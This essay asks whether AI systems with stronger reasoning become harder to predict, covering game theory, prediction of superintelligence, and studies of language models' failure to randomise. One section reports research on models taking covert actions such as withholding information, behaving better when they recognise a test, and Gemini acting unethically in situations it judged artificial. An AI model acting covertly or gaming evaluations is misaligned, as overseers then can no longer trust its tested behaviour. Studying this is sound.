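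If both patterns have the same length, the player who wins no more than half the rounds could have chosen a pattern that won every round. The gain from switching doesn't shrink as the machines become more powerful. Li and Deng prove that machines with growing and almost equal power can approach equilibrium in every two-player game if their pattern lengths always differ, but not in Matching Pennies if the lengths are always equal.

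Matching Pennies no longer has an equilibrium if machines can use shorter patterns, because one player can always gain at least a third of the rounds by changing strategy. If the player with the longer pattern wins less than two thirds of the rounds, that player can switch to the opponent's pattern length and win every round. If that player already wins at least two thirds, the opponent wins at most one third and could win at least two thirds by reversing every move.

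Li and Deng treat a failure to reach equilibrium as a form of trade, because the players keep changing their strategies. They use the word loosely, since the players don't exchange anything. They also suggest that under-using computing power makes a machine harder to predict. But the proof assumes that a player who considers switching knows the opponent's whole sequence. When the patterns have different lengths, a player may know every future move and still be unable to produce the right replies. If the machines could toss private coins, the usual equilibrium would return.

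## Whether stronger reasoning makes AI systems harder to predict

Li and Deng suggested that a machine may be harder to predict when it uses less of its computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, expects the opposite. At an AI conference in December 2024, he predicted that AI systems would come to reason through problems as people do, and added, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." He pointed out that even the best human chess players can't predict the best chess programs, according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Similarly, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol.

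A chess program compares moves by examining the positions that could follow them, often many moves ahead. A person who can't look as far ahead can't foresee the chosen move because they don't see why it is best. But because both players see the whole board and take turns, a perfect player could publish its plan in advance and still get the result it could guarantee in secret. An observer with an exact copy of the program, or a stronger program, could often predict the original program's moves. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, no amount of computing power helps an observer predict a player who chooses by tossing a coin in private.

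More reasoning can also make an agent easier to predict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who thinks long enough to notice that defecting is dominant will defect, and further thought won't change that choice. In the beauty contest, each further step of reasoning brings the guess closer to 0, a limit that an observer can also work out. Sutskever's claim therefore holds when the extra reasoning goes beyond what the observer can follow, but not when it leads to an answer the observer can also find.

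### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A beginner who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play equally well by making those moves. The beginner can't predict the moves, but can still predict that the grandmaster will win. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

Yudkowsky also explained how an unpredictable grandmaster differs from a random player. Suppose the beginner gives a probability for each move the grandmaster might make, and these probabilities are accurate on average. If a random player replaced the grandmaster and chose moves with the same probabilities, the beginner's forecasts of single moves would be just as good. But if the random player had a 10% chance of a serious blunder on each move, it would get through 40 moves without one only about 1.5%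 of the time, so the beginner would expect it to lose. The beginner knows that the grandmaster's moves, whatever they are, will work together towards a win.

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people could not foresee what would happen once machines became much more intelligent than humans. AI researchers use "Vinge's Principle" for the narrower claim that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one. Designers who build a system more intelligent than they are must therefore approve it without knowing exactly what it will do.

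The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof in Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?* that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict the system's overall results, or do better than chance at predicting its actions. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe.

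Yampolskiy's proof shows at most that a person can't predict every decision of a superintelligence unaided. It doesn't rule out predicting some decisions, including important ones. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence that wants only money will take $20 over $19.99. People can also predict a system without matching its skill. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can find a chess program's next move by running a copy of it. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is the real predictor, but a designer would still learn the move in advance. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent surprises a predictor more as the gap in intelligence between them grows. This fits chess better than it fits games with a dominant action.

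The philosopher Nick Bostrom has replied to such claims by arguing that some behaviour of economically rational agents remains predictable. In 2012 he gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would do: its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal, it may have inherited its motives from a human mind that it copies, or its situation may call for means that serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. The third ground supports forecasts of what an agent will seek but not when or how, much as an observer can expect a chess player to protect the queen without knowing which moves the player will choose. It also assumes that the agent pursues some goal consistently, which designers can't take for granted in current AI systems.

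### Language models in guessing games

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely pieces. Many recent models can also reason, which here means they write out intermediate steps before answering.

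Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o) play versions of the beauty contest. They recreated 16 situations from experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model for each situation. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The models guessed lower than people did. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2 when the target was two thirds of the average, compared with about 37 for Nagel's students. When the target was half the average, people guessed about 27, Claude guessed 12.7 and Llama guessed 2. The models were closer to equilibrium, but this didn't make them better players against people, because among Nagel's students a guess of 3 would have been much further from the target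 than a guess of 24.

With only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Guessing 0 can therefore never do worse than any other number, and it sometimes does better. The same models guessed low, but the researchers found no answer that correctly explained this. People often miss it too. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) cites an experiment in which only 11.9% of students and 37.7% of professionals at academic conferences chose 0.

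Larger models tend to guess lower. Alekseenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The smallest often guessed as high as people or higher, while the largest came much closer to 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports the same trend, and adds that a model keeps to one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. In games where people contribute less to a shared fund over time, the models' contributions don't decline. After a few rounds, a model may therefore be easier to predict than a person, who would adapt.

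The wording of the prompt can change how a model plays. Models guessed higher when Alekseenko and colleagues asked them to act like an angry person, or like someone who does badly on tests of careful thinking. Trencsenyi and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet increasingly detailed instructions for acting like a particular human player. The most detailed version brought Haiku's average number of reasoning steps to within 0.02 of the human average, but more detail moved Sonnet's average further from it. An observer who knows only the game and the name of the model may be badly wrong about how it will play.

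#### People who play against models

People expect models to reason further than other people do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate.

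Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, actually guessed 50, but the students who guessed 0 still won. Two guesses of 50 and one of 0 average about 33, so the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Practice may also explain part of the change, because every student faced people first. When the researchers excluded the one session that began with the human version of this game, the difference in average guesses fell to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

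These models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably guess much lower. But the experiment illustrates that, even with better models, a person's best guess depends on what the model will do, and a model's reputation for rationality is a poor guide to that.

### Language models that need to randomise

In Matching Pennies, a player who reasons well should be unpredictable to an opponent. But most language models almost always give the same answer, even though they draw their words at random.

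Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 attempts, and raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. All eight models tested switched from nearly always "0" to nearly always "1" as the requested probability passed one half. At exactly one half, models preferred certain words, such as "human" over "alien" or "sun" over "moon". Gemini dropped even its strongest preferences when the requested probability fell to 49%.

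Yang and Zhang also set problems that required the model to work out the odds. In one, a fragment of genetic material fitted two genes equally well, and earlier evidence favoured the second gene by three to two. Five models correctly concluded that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, then almost never chose it. In a version of Matching Pennies, they again worked out the right strategy but didn't carry it out. When the researchers presented a similar game as a contest between a start-up and a large company, the models tended to reason about what the rival would expect, and their answers became erratic.

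#### Lopsided Matching Pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster (not the Foster of Foster and Young) tested six newer models on Goeree and Holt's lopsided Matching Pennies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models. Anyone can download and run the other three, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

In one version, Row could win $80 with the top action but only $20 with the bottom one. Row would still choose the top action half the time at equilibrium. After reasoning, the six models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, about as often as Goeree and Holt's participants did.

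When the two prizes were equal, the models in Row's position chose each action about half the time overall, as the equilibrium requires. But they nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, rather than randomising, and the totals evened out because Foster had varied the order. Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. An opponent who knew the order could therefore predict almost every choice, even though the totals matched the equilibrium.

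The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the lopsided versions. In all the replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all those from Haiku in Column's position, the model calculated the equilibrium odds and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma noted that at equilibrium it would be tossing a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one". As Luce and Raiffa pointed out, an indifferent player has no reason to toss the coin. But if thousands of copies of a model all choose the same action, an opponent who has played a few of them can exploit the rest.

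Reasoning also made the models more predictable in a simpler task with no opponent. Foster asked them to choose one of two letters at random, each with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 answers after reasoning. Qwen never chose it after reasoning, and its average distance from the stated probabilities rose from 9 to 18 percentage points.

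Showing the models their earlier choices did little to help them choose randomly. When each letter was meant to have a one-half chance, five of the six models then switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, so an observer could usually predict the next letter from the last one. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that balance in about 12 of the 48.

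#### What happens when models can draw random numbers

Foster also gave the models a tool that supplied random numbers. When the instructions stated the odds, all six models used the tool almost every time and matched the odds about as closely as chance allows. In the game, where they had to decide whether to randomise, some stopped using it when one prize was larger.

| | Share of decisions in which the model drew a number when one prize was larger | Average distance from equilibrium, in percentage points |
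|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | nearly all | 2.2 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 85% | 4.8 |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 94% | 5.4 |
| **Qwen3.8** | 62% | 8.5 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 38% (at the largest prize) | 12.0 |
| **Gemma 4** | 7% | 19.1 |

Foster then used half of the replies to find an opponent's best action against each model, and the other half to measure how much that action would have earned. Against four of the models, the opponent could expect to earn 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. The opponent had no clear gain against Haiku and Luna.

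With the tool, Haiku comes close to the kind of unpredictability recommended in game theory. Someone who knew the model, the prompt and its past choices could forecast the odds of each move but not which one it would make next. When Haiku didn't have the tool, an observer could usually forecast the move itself. The models played for imaginary money and met each opponent only once, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to somebody exploiting them.

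Tests like these can also reveal the answer to the model. The prompts in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) named the equilibrium of both Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that plays close to equilibrium after reading such a prompt may not have worked it out itself.

### Variation between runs

The choices in these games are short. On longer tasks, two runs of the same model can diverge, so a forecast based on one run may fail for the next.

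Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how predictable models' mistakes are. They divided a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the error from individual answers scattering around that average. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

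The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. To check, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in attempts with more reasoning than usual than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

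This seems to support Sutskever, but when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The two results are compatible if an unusually long attempt is often a sign that the model is struggling. A model with more room to reason may also be better at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

Error-incoherence can also rise while a model's behaviour varies less, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. Error-incoherence has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the variance has halved, so the newer model's answers are easier to predict. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on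 easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy.

When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is useful for learning how a model usually answers a question, but it helps less when a single run takes irreversible actions.

Reasoning was therefore associated with more consistency in Foster's games and less on long tasks. In the games, reasoning removed variation because most runs reached the same conclusion after a few steps. On long tasks, a small difference early in a run can affect everything that follows. Neither result is about strict rationality. A strictly rational agent would always take its best option, so its choices would vary between runs only where options were tied or it received different information.

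### Models that predict themselves and each other

A designer could try asking a model what it would do. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that others can't get by observing them. They trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the first model's real answers. On simple tasks, the first model predicted itself better than the second model did, but the researchers couldn't reproduce this advantage on more complex ones.

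A model's stated strategy can be a poor predictor of what it does. The models whose stated strategy was to choose the first gene 40% of the time almost never chose it. Anyone relying on that figure would have misjudged the odds. Running the same prompt 20 times would have given a good forecast of both the odds and the next answer.

Predicting another player requires information about how that player thinks. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games in which each number of reasoning steps leads to a different action. In one, two players each name an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. Naming exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and naming exactly 1 less earns 8. A player who doesn't think about the opponent names 70. Someone who expects 70 names 68, someone who expects 68 names 66, and so on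 down to 50 after ten steps. In another game, the best number sometimes rises from one step to the next, so a model can't succeed just by subtracting the same amount each time.

When a prompt described how many steps of reasoning the opponent would take, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro generally chose the right reply, even after ten steps, whereas few people get beyond about four. But when the models had to infer the opponent's number of steps from 30 earlier moves, their accuracy fell sharply, and by different amounts in different games. Most mistakes came from using the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating the best response.

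Stronger reasoning therefore makes a model better at working out what follows from a belief about its opponent, but that belief can still be wrong. Zhang and Sarkar also found that the models' actions usually matched their written reasoning at every level, so an observer who could read the reasoning could usually have predicted the actions in these games.

### Tests that the model recognises

Designers often predict how a model will behave by testing it first. This works less well if the model can detect the test, because it then has information it won't have later.

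In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to a task. After training meant to prevent such actions, OpenAI's o3 took them in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But o3's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation was probably a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising this made covert actions rarer. The rate in ordinary use may therefore be higher than 0.4%.

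It is hard to say how much too low the figure is. Researchers can count only the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, and it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. The situations were also artificial and gave the model unusually strong reasons to act covertly.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a situation as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to behave unethically if it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation than if it suspected a trap. A designer would therefore need to know both whether the model has noticed a test and what kind of test it thinks it is in.

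A model that behaves well only in tests resembles Scriven's contrapredictive agent, but it only partly meets his conditions. It may be able to work out what the testers hope to see, but it usually lacks some of their information, such as whether they are reading its reasoning or have other tests that it hasn't recognised. There is also little evidence that current models aim to make predictions false. A model might behave well in a test because it expects to be graded, or because the prompt resembles examples from its training, regardless of what anyone predicts. Someone who understood the cause could still find its later behaviour easy to predict.

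### Rationality, inconsistency or weaker search

AlphaGo's 37th move is the clearest case of experts failing to predict a system because they couldn't examine enough of the game. A copy of the program could have helped them foresee the move. This difficulty will grow as AI systems take on problems that people can't solve. But it depends on the gap in ability between the system and its observer, and an observer who can use similar systems may be able to narrow that gap.

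Most of the unpredictability measured in language models comes from inconsistency. Their answers change with the order of the options and the wording of the prompt, and vary by chance between long runs. Knowing the exact prompt removes some of this unpredictability, and an observer can use repeated runs to estimate how likely each of the remaining possible answers is.

So far, rationality explains very little of why AI systems with stronger reasoning might be harder to predict. In the games where a rational player would have most reason to hide its next move, reasoning made models easier to predict. They did better only when they could draw random numbers from an external tool and chose to use it. Haiku's use of the tool is an early exception. As models become better at recognising when an opponent could exploit them, more of them may choose to randomise their moves, which would make them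 harder to predict for the reason that game theory gives.
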